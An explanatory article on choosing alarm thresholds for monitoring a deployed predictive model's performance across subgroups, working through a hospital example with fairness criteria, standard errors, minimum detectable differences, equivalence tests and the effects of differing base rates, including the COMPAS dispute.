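# Choosing alarm thresholds for monitoring a deployed model's performance across subgroups

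## What a subgroup alarm is and what its threshold decides

Hospitals, lenders, employers and public agencies use predictive models to estimate how likely a person is to fall ill, repay a loan or do well in a job. These models rarely work equally well for everyone. Subgroup monitoring measures how well a model works for each subgroup once it is in use. A subgroup is a set of people who share a recorded characteristic, such as sex, age band or ethnicity, or a combination of them. The monitor raises an alarm when the model appears to work worse for a subgroup, and the alarm threshold is the point at which it does so. If the threshold is too sensitive, staff spend time investigating gaps that are due only to chance, but if it is too lax, a real failure continues for longer, harming the people in the subgroup.

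Monitoring of any kind is still uncommon, at least in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Why a good average can go with a failing group

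An overall performance figure is an average that weights each group roughly by its size. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, the model can perform badly on it with little visible effect on the overall figure.

Accuracy can differ widely between subgroups. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, and it classified 87% of some 22,000 test images correctly. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups without using the patients' recorded characteristics. Accuracy in those groups ranged from 61% to 92%. In the worst group, the model gave a positive result for nearly every image, including 98% of those without an enlarged heart. Accuracy varied less, from 80% to 94%, across groups based on recorded information such as age,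 race or the angle of the X-ray. Some of the wider spread across the clusters reflects how common enlarged hearts were in each one (8% to 61%). The algorithm also used the model's own predictions, so it was likely to group images on which the model behaved similarly. Even so, the result suggests that a model's failures may not follow the categories in the patient record.

A gap can also open after deployment, which researchers call fairness drift. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on operations performed in US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and followed them to 2023, through 1.7 million cases in all. The model for pneumonia after surgery lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients, which opened a gap between them. Recalibrating the model on recent data from the whole population improved its results for both groups but did not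 close the gap. The same updates improved the model's predicted probabilities more for men, who accounted for about nine in ten cases, than for women, so updating a model on the whole population can also create a disparity.

Other causes lie outside the model. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied Google's mammography system at British screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They found that the system would have recalled 10.9% of women for further tests when the images came from a newer type of machine, against 6.3% with an older type from the same manufacturer. If one group of women mostly attends the clinic with the new machine, the change mostly affects them. Changes in how data is recorded can also affect performance. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*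 describes how new diagnosis codes, introduced during the coronavirus pandemic, worsened the predictions of models trained on the earlier codes. The patient population also changes when a hospital begins to serve a new district or a disease becomes more common.

### The measures, in a worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen 1,000 patients a month, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. The model flags patients it predicts will develop a certain illness. The base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs, is 10% in A and 20% in B, so there are 90 true cases in A and 20 in B. The model flags 80% of the true cases in each group, and half of the patients it flags are true cases.

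Group A:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 738 | 756 |
| Total | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Group B:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

All the usual performance measures for flags are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
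| True positive rate (sensitivity) | Flagged share of the ill | 80% | 80% |
| Missed-case rate | Unflagged share of the ill | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | Flagged share of those not ill | 8.9% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | Ill share of the flagged | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy | Share of all patients classified correctly | 90% | 80% |

Calibration is how closely the probabilities used to flag patients match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk fall ill.

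The tables also show how little the hospital-wide averages change when performance drops in one subgroup. Suppose the true positive rate in B falls from 80% to 50%, so that the model misses six more of B's patients every month. The true positive rate for the whole hospital falls from 80% to 74.5%, and overall accuracy falls from 89% to 88.4%.

A disparity is the difference or ratio between two groups on a chosen measure. The false positive rates above differ by 11 percentage points, or by a factor of 2.25. Which disparities count as unfair is a separate question, and there are four common criteria for deciding it.

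Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The hospital's model fails this requirement because it flags 16% of A and 32% of B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. First, a perfect model would fail wherever base rates differ; here it would flag 10% of A and 20% of B. Second, a model can pass by choosing well in one group and more or less at random in the other, as long as it flags the same share of each.

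They proposed two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(flag | ill, group A) = P(flag | ill, group B)

Equalized odds requires this and equal false positive rates. The hospital's model satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds. Hardt, Price and Srebro had in mind good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, where a positive prediction gives the person an opportunity. Illness is a bad outcome, but the flag brings care, so the same equation protects the patients who need that care.

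*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines calibration within groups as follows: among the people in each group to whom the model assigns the probability *z*, about a fraction *z* should have the outcome. The tables contain flags but no probabilities, so they cannot show whether the model is calibrated, though equal positive predictive values are a roughly similar property. The paper also proves that calibration and balanced errors are in general incompatible when base rates differ. The same month of results from one model is therefore fair by some criteria and unfair by others, so an organisation has to choose its measure before it can sensibly choose a threshold.

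### The parts of an alarm

An alarm rule consists of a measure, a comparison, a window of data, a boundary and a response. Commercial tools make most of these explicit. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a monitor in its Clarify tool that can track the difference between two groups in the share of positive predictions, which is a test of statistical parity. In the manual's example the window is two days and the allowed range runs from −0.1 to 0.1. The manual warns that two days may yield very few cases, and that a high or low value may then be pure chance. Clarify therefore computes a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value, and raises an alarm only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range. (According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, the tool has been closed to new customers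 since 30 July 2026.)

At the hospital, the groups differ by 16 points in the share flagged, which is more than the allowed 10. With one month of data, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 25 points. It overlaps the allowed range, so the rule produces no alarm. If the model, the patient population and the rates stay the same for three months, the additional data narrows the interval to about 10.5 to 21.5 points. The whole interval is then outside the allowed range, so the alarm goes off.

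The comparison deserves as much thought as the measure. A monitor can compare group B with group A, with B's own past, or with a fixed standard, and these can give different results. If a new blood test lowers the true positive rate from 80% to 65% in both groups, comparing the groups reveals no problem. If B's rate has been 65% since the first day, comparing it with its own past reveals no problem either. A fixed standard of, say, 75% would catch both. However, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that setting a separate standard for every subgroup may require extra data and so delay deployment, and that testing them all requires correcting for the number of tests.

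A shorter window detects changes in performance sooner but gives noisier estimates. Group B has 20 true cases a month, so a single patient changes its monthly true positive rate by five percentage points, compared with about one in group A.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe the response to an alarm as a search for the root cause, in which clinicians, IT staff, statisticians and the model's developer decide whether the model or the data feeding it needs correction. Harsher steps are harder to settle in advance. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists whether and when a change in fairness justifies pausing a tool as an unresolved problem. The choice of response affects the threshold because a hospital can tolerate many false alarms if it responds to each by reading 20 patient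 files, but not if every alarm switches the model off.

### Tolerance and boundary

"Threshold" often refers to two numbers. The tolerance is the largest disparity the organisation accepts without acting. It is a judgement about harm that no amount of data can settle. The boundary is the value the observed result must cross before the alarm sounds, and it allows for chance variation.

Dolin and colleagues keep the two apart in their notation. Let M₀ be the model's performance before deployment, M₁ its performance now, and τ the tolerated drop. The monitor starts from the hypothesis that

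M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

and rejects it only when a test statistic calculated from the data exceeds a critical value *c*. Clinicians should set τ, by asking what drop would matter to patients. The value of *c* follows from the number of cases and from how often the organisation is willing to be wrong.

Suppose the hospital tolerates a true positive rate in B up to 10 points below that in A. At that limit, the model would miss on average two more patients in B a month than if the rates were equal. One month the model catches 13 of B's 20 cases, or 65%, against 80% in A, so the observed gap of 15 points exceeds the tolerance. But if the true rate in B were still 80%, a result this bad or worse would occur by chance in about 9% of months. An alarm set at the tolerance would therefore go off regularly with nothing wrong. It is better to keep the tolerance at 10 points and set the alarm boundary beyond it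 while cases are few, moving the boundary closer as they accumulate. Raising the tolerance to 20 points would also reduce false alarms, but it would mean accepting twice the harm.

In a small subgroup, an alarm's silence is weak evidence that all is well, as the mammography study shows. Kelly and colleagues set a margin of five percentage points in advance and tested whether the system's true positive rate in each subgroup was below the first human reader's by more than that margin. Among women of mixed ethnicity it was 4.8 points lower, which is within the margin. But the subgroup contained only 21 cancers, so the difference amounts to one woman, and the confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to no difference. The system failed because passing required proof that any shortfall was within the margin. An alarm usually sounds only on evidence that the gap is too big, so it would have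 stayed silent on the same data.

A false alarm occurs when a monitor raises an alarm although the true disparity is within tolerance or nothing has changed. A missed change is a real deterioration beyond tolerance that raises no alarm. The detection delay is the time or number of cases between a real change and the alarm. Feng, Phillips and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated model that forecasts blood pressure, one new patient at a time. They altered the relation between the patients' data and the outcome at the 30th patient, and a control chart, a running plot with limits for normal variation, raised the alarm after a short delay, at the 35th. If a monitor needed 60 true cases to notice a fall in the true positive rate, the hospital would need 20 days to collect them in group A and three months in group B.

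### Late labels and missing group records

These delays assume that the hospital knows at once who was ill, which it often does not. The label, the true outcome against which staff check a prediction, may arrive weeks or years later. Kelly and colleagues allowed 39 months for cancers to be detected, so when they ran the system on live cases they monitored the recall rate instead. Such a proxy gives early warning that something has shifted, but a higher recall rate does not show whether the extra recalls found cancers. Treatment can also make labels misleading. If a flag prompts doctors to prevent the illness, the flag counts as a false positive, so a useful model can appear to get worse.

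Group membership may also be missing or wrong. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked the health records of 5.86 million US patients to census data. Race and ethnicity were missing from 19.3% of the health records and disagreed with the census data in another 8.0%. Disagreement was most frequent for some of the smallest groups, including American Indian and Pacific Islander patients. When members of B are recorded as members of A, the two groups' results mix and the measured gap usually shrinks. When the entry is blank, the case drops out of the subgroup monitoring. At the rate of missing entries in that study, the hospital's 20 true cases a month in group B would fall to about 16.

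## How small a disparity a small subgroup can reveal

The hospital in the example has 20 true cases a month in group B. It can use that number and the rates involved to calculate in advance how often chance alone will set off an alarm, and how large a real gap must be before the monitor is likely to detect it.

### The standard error of a gap

Suppose the model flags each ill patient with probability *p*. Among *n* ill patients, the share flagged varies by chance around *p*, with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Chance affects the two groups independently, so the variance of the gap is the sum of the two groups' variances. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance gap:

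SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

For one month, with a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, this gives

SE = √( 0.16/90 + 0.16/20 ) = √( 0.0018 + 0.0080 ) ≈ 0.099

or 9.9 percentage points. Group B accounts for more than four fifths of the variance. Twice as many cases in A would lower the standard error only to 9.4 points, while twice as many in B would lower it to 7.6.

The *n* in this formula is the number of ill patients, 20 of B's 100, because the true positive rate is calculated only from them. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this in its formulas by dividing the variance per patient by the base rate. For B that is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, and dividing by all 100 patients gives 0.0080 again. If B's base rate were 5%, only five of the 100 patients would be ill, and the standard error of the gap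 would be 18 points.

Measures that use more of the patients are more precise. In the same month, the gap in the share of patients flagged has a standard error of 4.8 points, about half that of the gap in true positive rates. In Singh and colleagues' example of an income-prediction model, auditing true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as auditing statistical parity. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, also found that audits of equal opportunity needed more data, because they use only people who had the outcome.

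A large dataset can therefore contain very few useful cases from a small group. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes an acute kidney injury dataset of 20,413 patients, of whom 508 were Asian. A random sample of 511 patients, the minimum one sample-size tool recommended for building the model, would include about 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would have had the injury.

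### An alarm set at 10 points

Suppose the alarm goes off whenever B's monthly true positive rate is at least 10 points below A's. Ten points is about one standard error, and a normal curve has about 16% of its area beyond that point on one side, so the rule gives a false alarm in about 16% of months in which the true rates are equal. Over a year of such months, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.84¹², or about 88%. Even if B's true rate fell to 70%, the alarm would go off in only half of all months.

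These figures use the normal approximation, which treats the observed gap as continuous even though patient counts are whole numbers. Summing the exact binomial probabilities over every combination of results in A and B gives 16.3% if a gap of exactly 10 points counts and 15.1% if it does not, so the approximation is good enough here.

The normal approximation is less accurate in the tails. A conventional test at the two-sided 5% level sets the threshold 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 19.4 points for one month of data. By the approximation, B should appear at least that much worse than A by chance in 2.5% of months. The exact figure is 3.3%, so false alarms against B are about a third more frequent than the hospital intended.

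### Intervals for small counts

The same weakness affects confidence intervals. The textbook interval for a single rate, often called the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the model flags all 20 of B's ill patients, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 20 patients are too few to rule out a lower true rate.

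Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the problem extends well beyond such extreme results. They calculated that when the true rate is 20%, as the model's missed-case rate is, a 95% Wald interval contains it 94.6% of the time with 30 cases but only 92.8% with 98, so more data made the interval less reliable. Raising the confidence level does not solve the problem. With 20 cases, the 99% interval contained the true rate only 88.3% of the time, averaged across all possible rates.

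Two alternatives are in common use. The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, keeps every rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. It never falls short of its stated confidence, but it is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval keeps every rate *p* for which the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from *p* instead of p̂:

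|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

This small change prevents the interval from collapsing to a point and pulls its centre towards 50%.

| 95% interval | 16 of 20 flagged | 20 of 20 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 62–98% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 58–92% | 84–100% |
| Exact | 56–94% | 83–100% |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or the similar Bayesian Jeffreys interval, for samples of 40 or fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) supports this recommendation with simulations of small language model tests in which each answer is either right or wrong. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated confidence even with far fewer questions.

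For a gap between two groups, they recommend a Bayesian method that takes a few lines of code. For each group, with *s* of its *n* patients flagged, the program draws thousands of plausible true rates from a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s*) distribution. It then subtracts one group's draws from the other's and takes the middle 95% of the differences.

All these intervals assume that cases are independent. If the same patient is admitted four times and the model misses the illness each time for the same reason, the hospital learns less than it would from four different patients. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignored such clusters were too narrow, and that a standard correction did not fix this in small samples.

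### The minimum detectable difference

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. At the two-sided 5% level the boundary is 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to land beyond it, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out:

minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

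The hospital can also turn this round to find how many months of data it needs for a given gap. If B's true rate falls to 70% while A's stays at 80%, then

months = 2.8² × ( 0.16/90 + 0.21/20 ) / 0.10² ≈ 9.6

An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall therefore requires about ten months of pooled data, with about 200 true cases in B. By then the model has missed about 20 more of B's patients than it would have at the old rate. A 5-point fall would take nearly three years to detect with the same probability.

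| Months pooled | True cases in B | Standard error with no gap | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9.9 points | 33 points |
| 3 | 60 | 5.7 | 19 |
| 6 | 120 | 4.0 | 13 |
| 12 | 240 | 2.9 | 9 |
| 24 | 480 | 2.0 | 6 |

(The last column is more than 2.8 times the one before it because chance variation grows as B's rate falls towards 50%. The one-month figure is rough.)

The table describes a test for any gap. If the hospital accepts gaps of up to 10 points and wants an alarm only for larger ones, the required sample size depends on the difference between the true gap and the tolerance. Singh and colleagues divide by the square of that difference in their sample-size formula. A true gap of 20 points takes less than three months to distinguish from zero, but almost eleven months to distinguish from a tolerance of 10.

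In a very small group, even an extreme result may not be enough to show a disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness (2025)* calculates, for statistical parity, how lopsided a model's predictions must be in a group of a given size before a test can detect a disparity. The same reasoning applies to true positive rates. If the expected rate is 80%, a one-sided exact test at the 5% level detects a shortfall only if the model flags at most 12 of 20 ill patients, or at most one of five.

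### Ways to detect smaller gaps, and what they cost

A longer window includes more cases from the subgroup, but it also mixes data from before and after a recent drop. Suppose the hospital always tests the latest ten months and B's true rate drops by 10 points. Five months later, half the window still dates from before the drop, so the expected gap in the pooled data is only 5 points. The test reaches its full sensitivity to the 10-point gap only after ten months, when all the data in the window comes from after the drop.

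The hospital could also wait to test a group until it has enough cases. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a rule of thumb for checking a model on new patients: at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each. B would reach 100 true cases in five months and 250 in just over a year. A minimum count prevents false alarms based on a handful of patients, but it leaves the group unmonitored until the group reaches that count. If the count restarts every quarter, B will never reach 100 and the hospital will never test it. It would be safer to keep showing staff B's results and their interval while the automatic alarm is off.

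When labels are expensive, the hospital can choose which patients' outcomes to verify. Say it can afford to verify 500 of its 1,000 patients a month. If it samples both groups in proportion to their size, it gets 45 true cases from A and 10 from B, and the standard error is 14 points. If it instead verifies everyone in B and 400 patients in A, the standard error falls to 11 points. The figure for A becomes slightly less precise, and the hospital must reweight the data before using it to estimate the model's overall performance.

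Singh and colleagues' ideal split samples each group in proportion to the measure's per-person standard deviation in that group. To detect a fall in B from 80% to 70%, the hospital would check about 2,270 patients from A and 1,840 from B, or about 4,100 in total, instead of the 9,600 it would see over the ten months. But B has only 100 patients a month, so collecting 1,840 would take a year and a half. The ideal split reduces the number of labels needed, but it helps only when there is a stock of unlabelled patients from B to draw on.

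The last remedy is to use the model's scores instead of its flags alone, since a flag shows only that a patient's score was above the cut-off, not by how much. If the scores of ill patients follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 70% means that scores have shifted down by about 0.32 standard deviations. Comparing average scores would detect that shift in about five months instead of ten.

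Using scores reduces the number of cases needed only if the whole curve shifts. If the model fails only for patients just above the cut-off, the average score barely changes even though the model stops flagging those patients. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested the use of scores on benchmark datasets, with an auditor who checked cases one at a time and stopped once the evidence was sufficient. Scores greatly reduced the number of cases needed in some audits of statistical parity. They helped less reliably with equal opportunity, and hardly at all when the true gap was close to the tolerance. A gap in average scores is also a different quantity from a gap in true positive rates, so it needs its own tolerance.

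Statisticians can also make the estimate for a small group more stable by using data from similar groups, but this can hide how the small group differs from the others.

### Why silence does not show parity

Suppose that in one month the model flags exactly 80% of the ill patients in each group. The observed gap is zero, so there is no alarm. But a 95% interval for the true gap, built by combining the two groups' Wilson intervals, runs from B being 15 points better to B being 23 points worse, so the hospital has not ruled out a gap more than twice its tolerance.

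A test that presumes no disparity cannot distinguish a small disparity from a lack of data, because it looks only for evidence against equality. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a simulation in which the true gap was always 0.15. The test certified the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating any group that the test does not certify as unresolved, and publishing its raw disparity, confidence interval, size and minimum detectable difference. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which tests an audit procedure on simulated patients, also reports a minimum detectable difference, based on the true cases in the smallest subgroup.

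Equivalence testing instead presumes that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the operator has to produce enough data to reject that hypothesis. Drug regulators have long used the method to check that a generic medicine behaves like the original. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, apply it to insurance prices, with three possible verdicts. The model passes if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", which is not a pass, and the firm must collect more data or escalate. For a test at the 5% level, they use a 90% interval because each end excludes 5%.

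The hospital is concerned only about B faring worse, so the model passes if the upper end of the interval for B's shortfall is below 10 points. After one month the interval extends about 16 points above the observed gap, so B would have to appear at least 6 points *better* than A for the model to pass. If the true rates are equal, the hospital needs about six months of data for an 80% chance of passing. If B's true rate is 5 points lower, which is still acceptable, it needs more than two years, and the results could be inconclusive for most of that time.

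Equivalence tests make poor alarms, because an alarm that went off whenever the hospital had failed to prove parity would go off for almost every small group, almost all the time. The hospital can use the ordinary test to trigger an urgent response, and the equivalence test to decide whether it may claim that the groups are treated alike. The margin that Kelly and colleagues set for the mammography system served the second purpose.

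*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) evaluates the company's own software, which recommends whether a US health insurer should approve a treatment or pass the request to a human reviewer. The study compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 cases and accepted differences in error rate between groups of up to 5 percentage points. For sex, with 6,505 usable cases, the confidence interval for the difference was narrow and well within that tolerance. The records gave a race or ethnicity for only 920 patients. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and an ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.80).

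They nevertheless reported the result for race as inconclusive, partly because the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. That reason alone is not fully convincing, because the simple interval ran from −4.8 to 3.7 points, just inside the tolerance, and would have passed by their own rule. The better reason is that the interval widened when they adjusted for the different medical guidelines that applied to each case. In one version it ran from −5.8 to 4.7 points, which is outside the tolerance, so the pass depended on leaving out a relevant adjustment.

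Some groups will never have enough cases for either test. When there is reason to suspect harm in such a group, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining how the system makes decisions, which features it uses and how staff apply it. In the hospital, that could mean reading the files of all four ill patients in B whom the model missed last month.

### One significance level, unequal protection

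Most monitors apply the same significance level to every group. This gives each group roughly the same rate of false alarms, but a disparity of a given size is more likely to go undetected in a smaller group.

Suppose the hospital compares each group's true positive rate with a fixed standard of 80%, and the rate falls to 70% in both groups. A test at the two-sided 5% level needs about 165 true cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Collecting that many takes less than two months in group A and more than eight in group B.

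Before the alarm, the model misses about 16 additional patients in each group, over two months in A and eight months in B. This arrangement could be defended on the grounds that it harms the same number of people in both groups. But those 16 patients are about 7% of everyone in B who falls ill in a year, compared with 1.5% in A. Someone in B is also exposed to the worse model for more than four times as long, only because fewer people from B come to the hospital.

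One option is to use a looser significance level for small groups. On six months of B's data, a test that allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the harmful direction has a 67% chance of detecting the fall to 70%. If the hospital allows 10%, the chance of detection rises to 87%. With two such tests a year, it would get a false alarm about B once every five years on average, instead of once every twenty. The extra false alarms seem a small burden if the hospital responds to each by reading some patient files.

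But loosening the level enough to detect the fall in B as quickly as in A would mean accepting a false alarm in almost a third of the hospital's tests. Staff who investigate B that often and find nothing may stop taking its alarms seriously, which would leave B worse protected than before. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, which uses the significance level while training a model, reports a similar trade-off in which a looser level protects smaller groups but makes the model less useful overall.

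How loose the level should be depends on what the alarm triggers. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the main concern, and early screening, where a missed disparity is worse. Given enough data, their certification test keeps the chance of a false finding at or below the chosen level for every gap within tolerance. Their screening tests let that chance rise for gaps close to the tolerance to find more of the gaps just beyond it. The hospital could likewise set two boundaries for B, a loose one that prompts a review of patient files and a strict one that must be crossed before anyone restricts the model or reports a violation.

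## What differing base rates do to a disparity alarm

The tests described so far assume that a model normally performs equally well across groups, so they treat a large enough gap as a sign of a fault. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another, no realistic model can achieve equality on every measure. Some gap will then exist even without a fault, and collecting more data makes the test more likely to raise an alarm about it.

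### The dispute over COMPAS

The problem became widely known through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, which developed the score, rejected the charge of racial bias and argued that a high score meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

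In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that with base rates this far apart, a score with equal positive predictive values for both groups must have unequal error rates.

### One equation links the measures

The proof needs only a count of people. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, true positive rate TPR and positive predictive value PPV. The model correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N* people. For each of them it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people without the outcome, since that is the ratio of wrong flags to right ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

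FPR = [ *p*/(1 − *p*) ] × [ (1 − PPV)/PPV ] × TPR

At the hospital, both groups have a true positive rate of 80% and a predictive value of 50%, so the middle term is 1. The false positive rate must be (0.1/0.9) × 0.8 = 8.9% in A and (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 20% in B. Retraining cannot equalize these two rates while the other two measures stay equal across the groups and the base rates don't change.

The hospital could instead look for a model with equal error rates. That would move the gap to the predictive value:

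| | Group A | Group B, current model | Group B, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% | 8.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| Share flagged | 16% | 32% | 23% |

The share flagged differs between subgroups in both versions. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) confirms that statistical parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ, and that the conflict disappears when base rates are equal.

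Suppose the hospital tests every measure against a gap of zero, at the usual two-sided 5% level. With the current model, the test on false positive rates has about a two in three chance of raising an alarm in the first month and a 99% chance after three months. If the model instead had equal error rates across subgroups, the test on predictive values would have an 89% chance of raising one after three months. In both cases an alarm will eventually sound, and the hospital will learn from it only what it could have calculated about the model before launch.

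Because the equation is a product, it also shows how much of a gap the base rates account for. In the COMPAS data, the odds of reoffending, *p*/(1 − *p*), were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. With equal predictive values and true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would also have been about 1.6 times as high. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended (72%, against 52% for white defendants). A somewhat higher predictive value for Black defendants offset part of the effect of that difference.

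### The same conflict in predicted probabilities

A hospital cannot escape the problem by monitoring probabilities instead of flags. Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups;
- balance for the positive class, which means that people with the outcome receive the same average score in both groups;
- balance for the negative class, which means the same for people without the outcome.

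They prove that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, meaning that the recorded data determine each person's outcome with certainty.

A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who are ill and *y* the average score of people who are not, and suppose that both are the same in A and B. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

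*p**x* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, and therefore *y* = [ *p*/(1 − *p*) ] × (1 − *x*)

If *x* is less than 1, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this in both groups only if *p* is the same in both. If *x* equals 1, *y* equals 0 and the prediction is perfect.

Real monitors allow some tolerance, so a second theorem in the same paper is more relevant. It shows that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of the two exceptions. If the hospital's scores are exactly calibrated and it tolerates a gap of 5 points in each of the two averages, ill patients in A must have an average score of at least 55%, which a good model might achieve. If it tolerates only 2 points, the minimum rises to 82%, which would require a nearly perfect model.

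### When only the base rate changes

Base rates also move over time. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse the case of a disease that becomes more common in one group while ill patients continue to look as ill patients did before, and healthy patients as healthy ones did. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, because each depends only on how patients of one kind appear to the model. The share flagged and the predictive value do change:

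share flagged = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

PPV = *p* × TPR / share flagged

If B's base rate rises from 20% to 25%, the share flagged in B rises from 32% to 35% and the predictive value from 50% to 57%. Group A now trails B by 7 points on predictive value, so a monitor could eventually raise an alarm about A, although nothing has changed in A. If B's base rate fell to 14%, its predictive value would drop to 39%, more than 10 points below A's. Staff would then look for a fault in the model, even though it works as well as before.

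Calibration also gets worse for B. By Bayes' rule, the rise in B's base rate from 20% to 25% multiplies each of its patients' odds of illness by 1.33, so those with a predicted risk of 30% now fall ill about 36% of the time. This is a problem if doctors act on the predicted risk, and the hospital can correct it by recalibrating the scores for B.

Equal changes in the base rates do not preserve statistical parity either. If the base rate rose by five percentage points in both groups, the share of patients flagged would rise by 3.6 points in A but only 3.0 in B, because the model separates ill from healthy patients better in A. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model can satisfy statistical parity both before and after a shift only if the changes in the groups' base rates are in one exact ratio.

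An error in the labels can have the same effect as a real shift in the base rate. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and missed-case rates. A hospital could easily make the same mistake if it records an illness on the day of diagnosis but counts a patient as healthy only after a year without a diagnosis. Its most recent labels will then include too many ill patients, and the predictive value will look too high.

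Base rates can also rise for another reason, which affects the measures differently. Suppose the disease behaves as before, but B's patients now include more people with the risk factors that the model already uses. The model flags a larger share of B's patients, but half of those it flags still fall ill, as do about 6% of those it does not flag.

| Group B | Before | Disease more common, patients look the same | More high-risk patients |
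|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| Share flagged | 32% | 35% | 43% |

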